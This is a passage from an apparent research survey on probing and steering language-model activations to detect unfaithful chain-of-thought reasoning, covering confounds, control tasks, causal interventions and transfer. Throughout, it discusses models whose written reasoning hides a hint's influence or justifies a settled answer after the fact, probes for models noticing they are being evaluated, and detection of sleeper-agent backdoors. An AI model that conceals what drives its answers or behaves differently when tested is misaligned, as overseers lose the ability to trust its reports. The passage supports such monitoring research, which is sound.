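When researchers take each class from a different dataset, a probe can succeed by recognising the dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, investigated this with three types of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks of each type:

- deductive tasks from LogiQA 2.0, which tests formal logic
- inductive tasks from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions
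- abductive tasks from αNLI, in which the model picks the better explanation for two observations

One study labelled every task with the reasoning type its dataset was meant to test. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, at layer 32 of 40, identified the type with 100% accuracy.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove all effects of format from the activations. They fitted a ridge regression that predicted each activation from its source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted these predictions and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among three classes. They concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

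Removing the source dataset from the activations by regression can't show whether the probe relied on format or on the type of reasoning, because source and label coincide exactly. Suppose one entry of the activation averages 5 on the LogiQA tasks, 2 on the ARC tasks and −1 on the αNLI tasks. A regression that includes the source predicts almost exactly these averages, and subtracting its predictions leaves an average near 0 for all three. A linear probe depends on such differences between classes, so it falls to chance. The same would happen if the model represented the type of reasoning perfectly and ignored format.

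Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed a genuine signal. They suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length, but leave that test for future work. When they compared just the two datasets with four options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.

The 33.3% accuracy they report for a classifier that uses only the number of options also looks wrong. Only αNLI has two options, so the classifier should identify every αNLI task and half of the others, for an accuracy of about 67%.

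The reasoning-type probe's perfect score is poor evidence that the model represents types of reasoning, because a probe for the source dataset also scored 100%. Sahoo and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the source-dataset score whenever a probe's classes come from different datasets. If the two scores are equal, however, only new data can show which property the probe uses.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, collected such data for probes that are meant to detect whether a model is being tested. These probes usually learn from exam questions and ordinary user prompts, which also differ in format. Devbunova added casual prompts from an evaluation dataset and rewrote user prompts as exam questions. The table gives the share of each group that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation:

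| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Evaluation | Exam | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user prompts | Ordinary use | Exam | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe followed the format whenever format and purpose conflicted. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone, without an exam layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than to formal language. Training on all four groups largely corrected the errors.

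That success doesn't prove that the second probe detects evaluation. Both groups of user prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while neither evaluation group does. The source therefore still predicts the label, even though the format no longer does. To remove both confounds, researchers would need evaluation prompts and user prompts from the same sources.

A faithfulness probe trained on several datasets can score high by detecting differences in their format if unfaithful reasoning is more common in some of them. Scoring each dataset separately removes most of these differences.

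### Trace length

The length of a chain of thought can correlate with its faithfulness label. Among annotated chains of thought that reached correct answers, Angdembay and colleagues found that the number of steps alone detected unfaithfulness with an AUROC of 0.622. A metric designed for the task, which counted steps not supported by the question or earlier steps, reached only 0.626. When they divided that count by the total number of steps, the AUROC fell to chance, so the metric had mostly been measuring length. The step-removal score changed little after they controlled for length.

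Another option is to match the classes on length. Devbunova's exam questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the raw user prompts. Devbunova divided the exam questions into 30 length ranges and sampled the same number of user prompts from each range. Unlike subtracting a linear prediction, matching also handles non-linear effects of length, but it requires throwing away examples.

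Length may also be part of what researchers want to detect. If models write less when they are justifying an answer they have already chosen, comparing only responses of similar length removes a real sign of unfaithfulness. A probe that fails on length-matched responses could still have made correct predictions on unmatched ones, but an overseer could have made the same predictions by counting tokens.

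### Visible text

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier tests whether the probe detects anything that isn't already in the words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a simple text-only classifier for probes that detect unsafe prompts. The researchers counted how often each word appeared in a prompt, gave rare words more weight, and fitted a logistic regression to the weighted counts. They did the same with pairs of adjacent words and with sequences of three to five characters, and also tried the number of characters alone. The character sequences worked best, so they compared the probes with that version. Using the same training and test splits for both makes the comparison fair.

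The strength of a text baseline depends on its classifier as well as its features. Subhnil and colleagues found that logistic regression did worse than an ensemble of decision trees on the same features, so they used the ensemble. They also decided in advance that a probe would count as using information from the activations only if it beat the best baseline without activations by at least 0.05 AUROC.

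Their probe for right answers led by only 0.03 to 0.04, which fell short of that margin. But the lead was statistically distinguishable from zero, and adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction. A fixed margin can also be arbitrary. In the same study, a classifier for types of failure beat its baseline by 0.055 on the larger model and 0.049 on the smaller one, so it met the margin only on the larger model.

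Removing the most predictive words is a more direct test. When *The Illusion of Intent* removed such words, the AUROC of its probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which shows that the probes relied heavily on vocabulary. A probe that had only lost its signal would score about 0.5, but these probes ranked the benign request above the malicious one in nearly all pairs. The edits may therefore have also introduced a misleading cue.

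Text baselines are also limited. A model's activations are computed from the text, so a sufficiently good text classifier could in principle match any probe. A probe that beats the available classifiers is useful alongside them, but the information it detects could still be in the text. Researchers should also check whether a probe that decodes an answer is only detecting the next name the model will write.

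### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also succeed because it has enough capacity to memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a task that has random labels. They studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control:

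| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network is much better at memorising, so its 0.1-point advantage is weak evidence that ELMo contains information that a linear probe misses. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on word identity.

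Other researchers have questioned the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. This makes the control task unnaturally simple, and the best strategy is to memorise the tags and guess the most common one for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. In that paper, a probe that worked by prompting the language model predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective.

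For faithfulness probes, the larger problem is that selectivity doesn't detect confounds. If difficulty predicts the label, a probe that detects only difficulty will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will be highly selective. High selectivity therefore shows only that the probe found some pattern related to the labels, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents it as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

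The control also requires that the items given random labels appear in both the training and test data, as words do. If researchers assign a random label to each question and keep all versions of a question on one side of the split, no probe can predict the test labels better than chance, so selectivity gives no information beyond the ordinary score. Shuffling labels, as in the permutation tests used to correct for choosing among layers, likewise checks for chance results but not for confounds.

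Researchers can adapt control tasks to test a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether activation patching with a chain-of-thought activation will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from earlier positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position. In one control, every activation at a given position has the same random label. In another, the researchers shuffle the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other connection between labels and activations. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on the Llama model and 0.263 on the Qwen model, so they must detect more than position.

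The same method would work for hint correctness. In the invented example, researchers could shuffle the "motivated" and "aligned" labels separately among correct hints and among wrong hints. A control probe trained on these labels could still reach an AUROC of 0.80 by detecting whether the hint was correct, so the same score from the real probe would not be evidence that it detected anything else.

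### A checklist of confounds and controls

| Confound | Control | Result that would count against the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty | Fit a probe to the question without the hint or reasoning; compare cases within one question | The question-only probe does about as well, or the score within questions is near 0.5 |
| Correctness | Compare cases with the same unhinted correctness and hint correctness; score right and wrong answers separately | The AUROC falls to about 0.5 within these groups |
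| Hint wording | Test on a wording or kind of hint that was not in the training data | The AUROC falls to about 0.5, or a text classifier does as well |
| Dataset format | Include every label in every format and from every source | Predictions follow the format or source when it disagrees with the label |
| Trace length | Train a classifier on length alone; match the classes on length | Length alone does about as well, or the signal disappears after matching |
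| Visible text | Train a strong text classifier on the same labels and splits | The text classifier does about as well |
| Memorised groups, such as words or positions | Give each group a random label; shuffle the real labels within groups | The control probe does about as well |

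## From a decodable property to a cause

Even a probe that passed all of these controls would show only that activations and labels are related. Researchers often want to conclude more than that, so it helps to separate three claims:

1. The property is decodable. A probe can predict it from activations.
2. The model uses the direction. Changing the activations along that direction changes what the model does.
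3. The direction is the mechanism of unfaithful reasoning. A hint shifts the activations along it, and this shift is what leads the model to write reasoning that doesn't reflect the hint.

The second claim can be true without the third. A model's output layer has a vector for every token, and adding the vector for "B" to the final activation makes the model more likely to answer B, whether or not its reasoning was faithful.

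The first claim is the least surprising, because a model writing its reply can use the prompt only through the activations at the prompt's tokens. These activations and the model's weights determine the probability of every possible reply, and they determine the reply itself if the model always picks the most probable token. The activations must therefore contain, in some form, the information that a pre-generation probe is trained to detect, except for whatever depends on random sampling. A successful probe also shows that a weighted sum can extract this information from one activation.

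### Probe weights and the direction the model uses

A probe's weights may not point along the direction in which faithful and unfaithful cases differ. Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n. The signal s is 1 for unfaithful chains of thought and −1 for faithful ones, and n is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe is w = (1, −1), because h₁ − h₂ = s, which cancels the noise. This probe gives h₂ as large a weight as h₁, although h₂ contains no signal.

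The average activation is (1, 0) for unfaithful cases and (−1, 0) for faithful ones, so the classes differ only along (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain imaging in 2014. Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which here has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1):

Cov(h)w = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0).

Brain researchers now do this routinely. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its decoders' weights this way before comparing brain regions.

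The distinction matters when researchers intervene on the model. Suppose later layers use h₁ to decide whether to mention a hint and h₂ for something unrelated, such as the subject of the question. Steering along (1, −1) would change both entries. Removing the probe's direction would not remove the signal, because it turns (s + n, n) into (n + s/2, n + s/2). The original probe would then score every case 0, but h₁ would still contain half of the signal and h₂ would contain the other half. Either entry alone would separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.76. Removing (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n), which contains no signal.

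In real models, a probe's weights and the covariance-corrected direction can differ widely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, by Mehrafarin and Konstas, compares the two for 150 probes. The median cosine between them was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Qwen-2.5-7B, which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees. The corrected direction almost coincided with the difference of means (median cosine 0.99), and it changed less than the weights did when the researchers refitted the probes on different questions.

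The difference of means isn't necessarily the direction the model uses either. A later layer might compute h₁ − h₂ as the probe does, or it might use some other entry that correlates with both. To find out, we have to change the activations and observe the result.

### Steering, ablation and activation patching

Three kinds of edit are common. In the formulas below, h is the original activation, h′ is the edited one, and v is a direction of length 1.

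| Method | Edit |
|---|---|
| Steering | h′ = h + αv |
| Ablation | h′ = h − (h·v)v |
| Activation patching | h′ = h_source, the activation from another run |
| Patching along one direction | h′ = h + ((h_source − h)·v)v |

Steering tests whether the direction v can change a model's behaviour. Researchers choose a layer, a set of token positions and a strength α, then add αv to the activations there. They let the model continue and compare its replies with its unedited ones.

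Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction, by setting the activation's component along it to zero. Removing one direction may leave the property decodable, as in the example. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore fitted a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this on what was left until linear probes failed. They then measured how much the model's word predictions worsened. Probe accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on that property.

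In activation patching, researchers save an activation from the model's run on one prompt and substitute it for the corresponding activation during a run on a second prompt. If the second run's answer changes to match the first's, the saved activation contained something that can determine the answer. Patching along a single direction replaces only the activation's component along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

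All of these edits can change behaviour simply by disrupting the model. The usual control is to repeat the edit with random vectors of the same length. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given vector, so it rarely overlaps much with the direction under test. But activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a random vector lies largely outside them, where the model may be less sensitive to changes. A stricter control would be to shuffle the labels, recompute the difference of means and scale it to the same length.

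Researchers also need to check that the model still writes sensible text after steering. A model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions changes about half of its answers, which could look like a strong effect. Testing several steering strengths helps to reveal this. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that the effect of steering rose to a peak and then collapsed at about twice the best strength, though it studied whether models stay faithful to the user's task, not whether their reasoning is faithful.

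Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used carefully controlled ablations in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They ran five models on each question with a chain of thought and without one (the direct run). They then found the features active at the answer position in both runs using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a learned set of thousands. Removing these shared features from the direct run lowered the probability of its answer. Removing equally many random features that were active only in the direct run had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the edit.

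Overlap between the two runs predicted this effect poorly. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median drop in probability, compared with 50% by chance. A feature's appearance in both runs is therefore weak evidence of how much the answer depends on it.

The drop is weaker evidence of faithful reasoning than Wang and colleagues suggest. They kept only cases in which both runs gave the same answer. Some of the shared features may represent the answer the model is about to write, and removing those features would make that answer less probable whether or not the reasoning had contributed to it.

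### An illusion in subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching along one direction can produce an effect that doesn't occur in the model's normal computation.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when a hint is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second entry would change the answer, but it stays at 0 on ordinary prompts, with or without the hint. Copying the whole activation from the hinted run into the unhinted one therefore changes only the first entry, so the answer stays the same.

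Suppose we now patch only along v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its component along v is (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), and the answer changes because the second entry has moved. The edit combines an entry that tracks the hint but has no effect on the answer with one that affects the answer but never responds to the hint, so v wrongly appears to carry the hint's influence.

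Comparing the result with a full patch reveals the problem, because copying one component shouldn't have a larger effect than copying everything unless the remaining components have the opposite effect. In this example, the difference of means is (2, 0), so patching along it would correctly show no effect. Directions that researchers find by searching for the largest change in behaviour are more likely to have this problem. Steering has a related weakness, because adding a large enough vector can move the activations to values they never take on ordinary prompts.

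### Steering the model's answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the directions that predict a yes-or-no answer before the model reasons also influence that answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of the difference-of-means vector at every token it generated, to push the model towards the opposite answer. For comparison, they used random vectors of the same length, orthogonal to the probe direction, and drew a new one for each question.

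Steering along the probe direction changed more answers than steering along random directions for every model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest of the five models, mainly because random vectors affected them less. Random steering generally levelled off at about 50% of answers changed, as expected if the model were guessing. Strong steering also produced more replies with no readable answer, which ended most of the sweeps early.

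The random baseline used 50 questions, including some the model had answered wrongly, while the main test used only questions it had answered correctly. If models are less certain when they are wrong, their answers would change more easily, so this mismatch might make the baseline look stronger than it should. The mismatch therefore probably doesn't explain the probe direction's advantage.

One steered model justified the opposite answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the conclusion follows from a false premise. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. They argue that confabulation shows the model can still reason, and that non-entailment shows the answer can change by a route that bypasses the written reasoning.

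However, many steered replies showed neither pattern. To check their automatic judge's consistency, the researchers had it reclassify 200 replies. It had originally classified 47 of them as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as a third category, with a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. General damage to the model's reasoning may therefore have played a larger part than the two highlighted patterns suggest, although it can't explain why the probe direction beat random ones.

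The placement of the edit also limits the conclusion. The researchers added the vector at every generated token, including those that stated the answer, so it could have biased the choice of answer directly. They acknowledge this and say that stopping the edit before the final answer would help separate the two effects. The edit also began only after the colon where the probe had read the activation, so it never changed the early activation that supposedly contained the settled answer.

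This is good evidence for the second claim, that the direction can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the model settled on its answer before reasoning. A direction representing "plausible" would have the same effect if it made the model more likely to write favourable premises and then answer yes. A more direct test would edit only the activation at the colon and then let the model write its reasoning.

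In GPT-OSS-20B, the one model trained to reason at length, steering changed hardly more answers than random vectors did, even on the anachronism task, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. If this model relies mainly on its written reasoning, as Cox and colleagues suggest, the early signal would be decodable but mostly unused. Alternatively, the model may use the signal at layers or positions that their method didn't reach.

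### Is the error signal only diagnostic?

Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a different target, the signal their probes use to predict whether a maths solution is wrong. They call this signal "diagnostic, not causal" because four attempts to use it did not meaningfully improve the models' accuracy.

Two of those attempts didn't test causation, because they never changed an activation. In one, the model wrote up to 12 solutions and the researchers kept the one the probe scored as least likely to be wrong. With 12 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, at least one was right for 88% of problems, but the probe's choice was right for only 62%, compared with 75% for the most common answer. In the other attempt, the researchers asked the model to revise its solution. Doing this for every problem slightly lowered accuracy.

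The probe may fail to select good solutions because much of its success comes from recognising hard problems, which does not help in choosing among solutions to the same problem. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the average scores for Qwen2.5-3B differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below the roughly 0.95 across different problems.

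The third attempt steered the models by changing each activation h to h − α(h·v)v, where v is the normalised vector of probe weights. Setting α = 1 ablates the component along v, and higher values reverse it. At α = 1, accuracy rose from 53% to 55% for the 3B model and from 60% to 61% for the 7B model. At α = 8, it fell to 47% for the 3B model and rose to 64% for the 7B model. The paper reports no comparison with random directions.

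These results would fit a signal that had no influence, but they would also fit an experiment that removed the wrong direction. The researchers took the direction from the probe's weights, which can be far from the direction along which right and wrong solutions differ. The paper's simplified code also fits the weights to standardised activations and shows no conversion back to the original scale before steering. If the full experiment worked the same way, the edit didn't remove the quantity that the probe measures.

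Yuan and colleagues regard the fourth attempt, activation patching, as the strongest test. They chose problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, and put activations from a right solution into a new attempt, or blended the two. They also tried subtracting the error direction on the same problems. The accuracies were:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.33 |
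| Replace with activation from a right solution | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Blend, 30% from the right solution | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Blend, 50% from the right solution | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Subtract error direction, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Subtract error direction, α = 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

According to the abstract, patching destroys coherence entirely, but that is true of the even blend, not full replacement. Two solutions to the same problem can differ in wording and length, so an activation from one may not fit the text of the other, and a mixture may fit neither. The collapse shows that the model couldn't continue from the blended activation. It is weak evidence about the error signal, which was only a small part of what the researchers replaced.

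Subtracting the direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47, but this is weak evidence against the claim that the signal has no causal role. All the 7B figures in this table are multiples of 1/15 after rounding, so there may have been only 15 problems, in which case the increase is two more right answers. Even if no other answer changed, both changes would be improvements a quarter of the time by chance. The increase also didn't appear in the larger steering test, where accuracy at α = 0.5 stayed at 60%. However, the 7B result also doesn't justify confidence that the direction has no effect.

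A single direction is also unlikely to control correctness. In one of the paper's examples, the model calculates a week's milk production by multiplying the daily amount by 30 instead of 7. Fixing this error requires changing one number, while fixing another might require a different formula. The probe could detect something common to many errors, such as uncertainty, even though no single edit would fix them all. Acknowledging a hint is a more uniform behaviour, so we can't infer from these failures whether researchers can steer faithfulness.

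Researchers could also search directly for a steering vector that minimises the error in the model's answers. *ChainSearch* (2026) does this in a model with three million parameters, and also steers with probe weights and mean differences. If the best vector found this way failed on new problems, that would be better evidence against a single direction for correctness than the failure of one probe's weights.

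### Probes trained on patching outcomes

Mehrafarin and Konstas labelled activations by the outcome of an intervention. They copied activations one at a time from a model's chain of thought into the last token of a prompt asking for just the answer, and labelled each one "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Only 17% of Llama's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering, averaged over 25 tasks.

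Linear probes predicted these labels on new questions with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80. Each label records what happened when the researchers inserted that activation, so the labels measure a causal effect, which correctness labels don't. But the probes still show only correlation. They may detect a feature that recovering activations share but that doesn't cause the recovery.

The researchers then built a direction for each question by taking the average of its recovering activations and subtracting half the average of its failed ones. Before the model began its answer, they rotated the last prompt activation to point in this direction without changing its length.

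| Prompt or edit | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Qwen-2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direction for each question | 85% | 86% |
| Average of failed activations | 9% | 16% |
| One direction for each task | 46% | 50% |

These are large effects, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide which activations counted as recovering. On a question whose answer is "True", the recovering activations are those that make the model output "True", so the direction might only represent that answer. This would also explain why averaging the directions over a task removed the benefit, since different questions have different answers. On arithmetic tasks, however, the edited models wrote out short calculations, which suggests that the directions did more there than supply a final answer.

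The same study shows that an intervention can fail because of how researchers apply it. Rotating the activation once towards the average recovering activation gave accuracies of 80% and 82% for the two models. Repeating the full rotation at every generated token reduced accuracy to 6% for both. Researchers who had tried only the repeated rotation might have concluded that the direction had no useful role.

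### Steering models to acknowledge hints

Work on steering faithfulness has mostly tried to make models acknowledge hints. In early work, Ley and colleagues edited attention heads along their probes' weights, but faithfulness barely improved, accuracy tended to fall, and the best editing strength and number of heads differed between datasets.

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports that, in the best setting, steering recovered monitorability in 46% of the chains of thought that were unfaithful without it. Side effects were below 5%. Steering vectors built from artificial examples worked about as well as those built from the models' own reasoning.

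Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely this works across three models, three datasets and four kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. They measured the net change, which is the share of chains of thought that began to acknowledge the hint minus the share that stopped. Steering increased acknowledgement reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3-12B. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the net increase was 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6 on GPQA.

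A probe's score didn't predict how well steering would work. These are the GPQA results for Gemma-3-12B:

| Hint | Probe AUROC | Began to acknowledge | Stopped acknowledging | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 0.61 | 22% | 16% | +6 points |
| Metadata | 0.64 | 19% | 15% | +4 points |
| Grading code | 0.66 | 15% | 15% | +1 point |
| Unethical insider tip | 0.64 | 28% | 9% | +18 points |

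Some net changes don't match the other columns because of rounding. For the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, the probes did slightly better, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.69, but the net changes ranged from −7 to +2 points. The comparison is rough because the researchers steered at whichever layer had the best probe score on the test data, and that layer varied widely. Still, a more decodable property was not easier to control.

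The table also shows why counting only improvements can mislead. Under steering, 15% of chains of thought began acknowledging the grading hint, but an equal share stopped acknowledging it.

Where steering worked, the choice of vector made little difference. On MMLU, four ways of constructing the vector gave increases of 24 to 28 points. Vectors built for one hint or dataset also worked about as well on others. The effect of a transferred vector depended mainly on how easy it was to steer the model in the new setting, not on how well the vector had worked in its original one. The experiments compare steered runs only with unsteered ones, not with runs steered by random vectors. Random vectors would probably not produce an increase of 26 points, but they would be a useful check on the smaller effects.

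Reasoning that acknowledges a hint more often isn't necessarily more faithful. Nguyen and colleagues included cases in which the hint may not have affected the answer, and mentioning it in those cases could make the reasoning less faithful. Steering might also make the hint more influential by drawing the model's attention to it, but they found little sign of this. On MMLU, the share of answers matching the hint rose only from 32% to 35%, while the share of those answers whose reasoning didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%.

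That result would be useful to an overseer even without an explanation. But the vector may simply make the model more likely to discuss hints. One of the four construction methods optimised the vector to make the model write that it will consider the hints in the problem, and it worked as well as the others. The experiment therefore supports the second claim for acknowledgement, but it doesn't show that models leave out hints because their activations are low along this direction.

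### The TrueThinking direction

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, steered whether a model's answer depends on a particular written step. They first scored each step s by changing its numbers slightly to make s′ and measuring how much the probability of the model's final answer a changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact (C) and with their numbers changed too (C′):

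score = ½ × [|P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)|].

The second term detects steps that repeat or check earlier work. For example, changing a checking step might reduce the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 when they contain errors. The score is (0.02 + 0.50)/2 = 0.26, while a test using only intact steps would give 0.02. In a distilled Qwen model's solutions to competition maths problems, only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7.

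The researchers subtracted the average activation of steps with a score of 0 from that of steps scoring at least 0.9. They call the result the TrueThinking direction and tested it in two ways. The engagement test starts with a step containing an error that didn't affect the model's right answer. They add the direction to the step's tokens and count how often the answer becomes wrong. The disengagement test starts with an error that did mislead the model. They subtract the direction and count how often the right answer returns. The direction comes from AMC, a set of competition problems, and AIME is a harder set. The table gives the share of answers that changed as intended:

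| Model and problems | Engagement, random vector | Engagement, TrueThinking | Disengagement, random vector | Disengagement, TrueThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AMC | 4.0% | 55.0% | 26.9% | 55.7% |
| Llama, AMC | 3.5% | 17.6% | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| Nemotron, AMC | 4.5% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen, AIME | 1.5% | 55.5% | 21.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama, AIME | 2.5% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 47.1% |
| Nemotron, AIME | 6.5% | 39.0% | 76.5% | 91.2% |

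The TrueThinking direction beat random vectors of the same length in every row, including on problems from a different source. But each figure is the best result across all layers, which inflates both scores. Random vectors also came fairly close in some disengagement tests. Disturbing the tokens that contain the error may be enough to make the model fall back on the intact steps before them.

The engagement test has a different weakness. It counts any wrong answer as evidence that the model has begun to use the faulty step, even an answer that doesn't follow from the error. Steering could have disrupted the calculation in some other way. Checking whether the new answer matches the planted error would distinguish these explanations.

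A third test avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues found cases where the model wrote a correct check of its work but still gave a wrong answer based on faulty earlier steps. Adding the direction to the check restored the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. This result is more convincing because general damage rarely produces right answers, although the figure again comes from the best layer. It suggests that the direction can increase how much the answer depends on a written step. The test does not show whether the model normally varies along this direction when it disregards a step.

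### Testing the mechanism

The third claim needs an experiment that tests whether a natural cause of unfaithful reasoning, such as a hint, changes the model's behaviour through the direction v. Researchers could run the same question with and without the hint and confirm that the hint shifts the activations along v. They could then rerun the hinted prompt with the component along v set to its value from the unhinted run. If v carries the hint's influence, the model should return to the answer it gave without the hint about as often as when they replace the whole activation.

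Suppose replacing the whole activation restored the original answer in 60% of motivated cases, while replacing only the component along v restored it in 5%. The direction would then carry little of that activation's influence on the answer, even if strong steering along v could change nearly every answer. If replacing the component restored the answer in 55% of cases, the direction would be a good candidate for the mechanism. Researchers would still have to rule out the subspace illusion and check that the edit didn't work just by making the original answer more likely on any prompt.

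The same experiment could examine why a model leaves a hint out of its reasoning. It would compare runs that mention the hint with runs that don't, and the outcome would be whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The direction that affects whether a model mentions a hint may differ from the direction that changes its answer, so an edit that makes the model mention hints might not change how much they influence its answers.

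## Whether a probe carries over to new cases

An overseer wants to detect unfaithful reasoning that arises naturally, but researchers mostly train probes on cases they have constructed, because labelled natural cases are scarce. In the two open models that Angdembay and colleagues could probe, annotators had labelled only 221 chains of thought as unfaithful. A probe is therefore useful in practice only if it also detects kinds of unfaithfulness it wasn't trained on.

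Probes for a property other than faithfulness offer an encouraging precedent. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Linear probes built from generic question-and-answer pairs, which contained no information about the trigger, predicted this misbehaviour with AUROCs above 0.99. They worked across several base models and triggers. But behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model may be unusually easy to detect.

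### From wrong answers to right answers

Angdembay and colleagues fitted separate probes to annotated chains of thought with wrong answers and with right ones. In each model, only one of the two probes passed the permutation test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe fitted to the 144 chains with wrong answers passed, and its AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.71 when the researchers held out one set of questions at a time. The probe fitted to the 163 chains with right answers did not pass. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe fitted to the 200 chains with right answers passed, and the one fitted to the 126 chains with wrong answers did not.

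The researchers then tested each probe on the other group from the same model. They averaged the AUROC over all layers to avoid picking a layer that scored well by chance. The four averages were between 0.522 and 0.574, and none was distinguishable from guessing. The researchers hypothesize that unfaithful errors and post hoc justifications of right answers are different phenomena that the models encode along different directions.

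These null results are weak evidence for that hypothesis. Llama's right answers include only 26 unfaithful cases, so at a single layer a probe with a true AUROC of 0.60 would fail a 5% significance test about half the time. Label noise would also make transfer harder to detect. In every transfer test, the probe had to be trained or tested on the group whose labels no probe had reliably predicted, so the test could easily have failed even if the two kinds of unfaithfulness shared a direction.

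### From constructed examples to annotated ones

Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on two kinds of constructed example. For instructed rationalisation, they had told the model to justify a given answer. This provided 229 chains of thought from Llama and 277 from Qwen. For the hint data, they had 185 changed answers and 428 ordinary solutions from Llama, and 70 and 464 from Qwen. All of these chains end in right answers. The table shows how well each probe detected annotated unfaithfulness, again averaged over layers:

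| Training examples | Annotated test cases | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Wrong answers | 0.431 (not significant) | not reported |
| Instructed | Right answers | 0.557 (p = 0.116) | 0.517 (p = 0.37) |
| Hint | Wrong answers | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.484 (p = 0.741) |
| Hint | Right answers | 0.555 (p = 0.108) | 0.425 (p = 0.930) |

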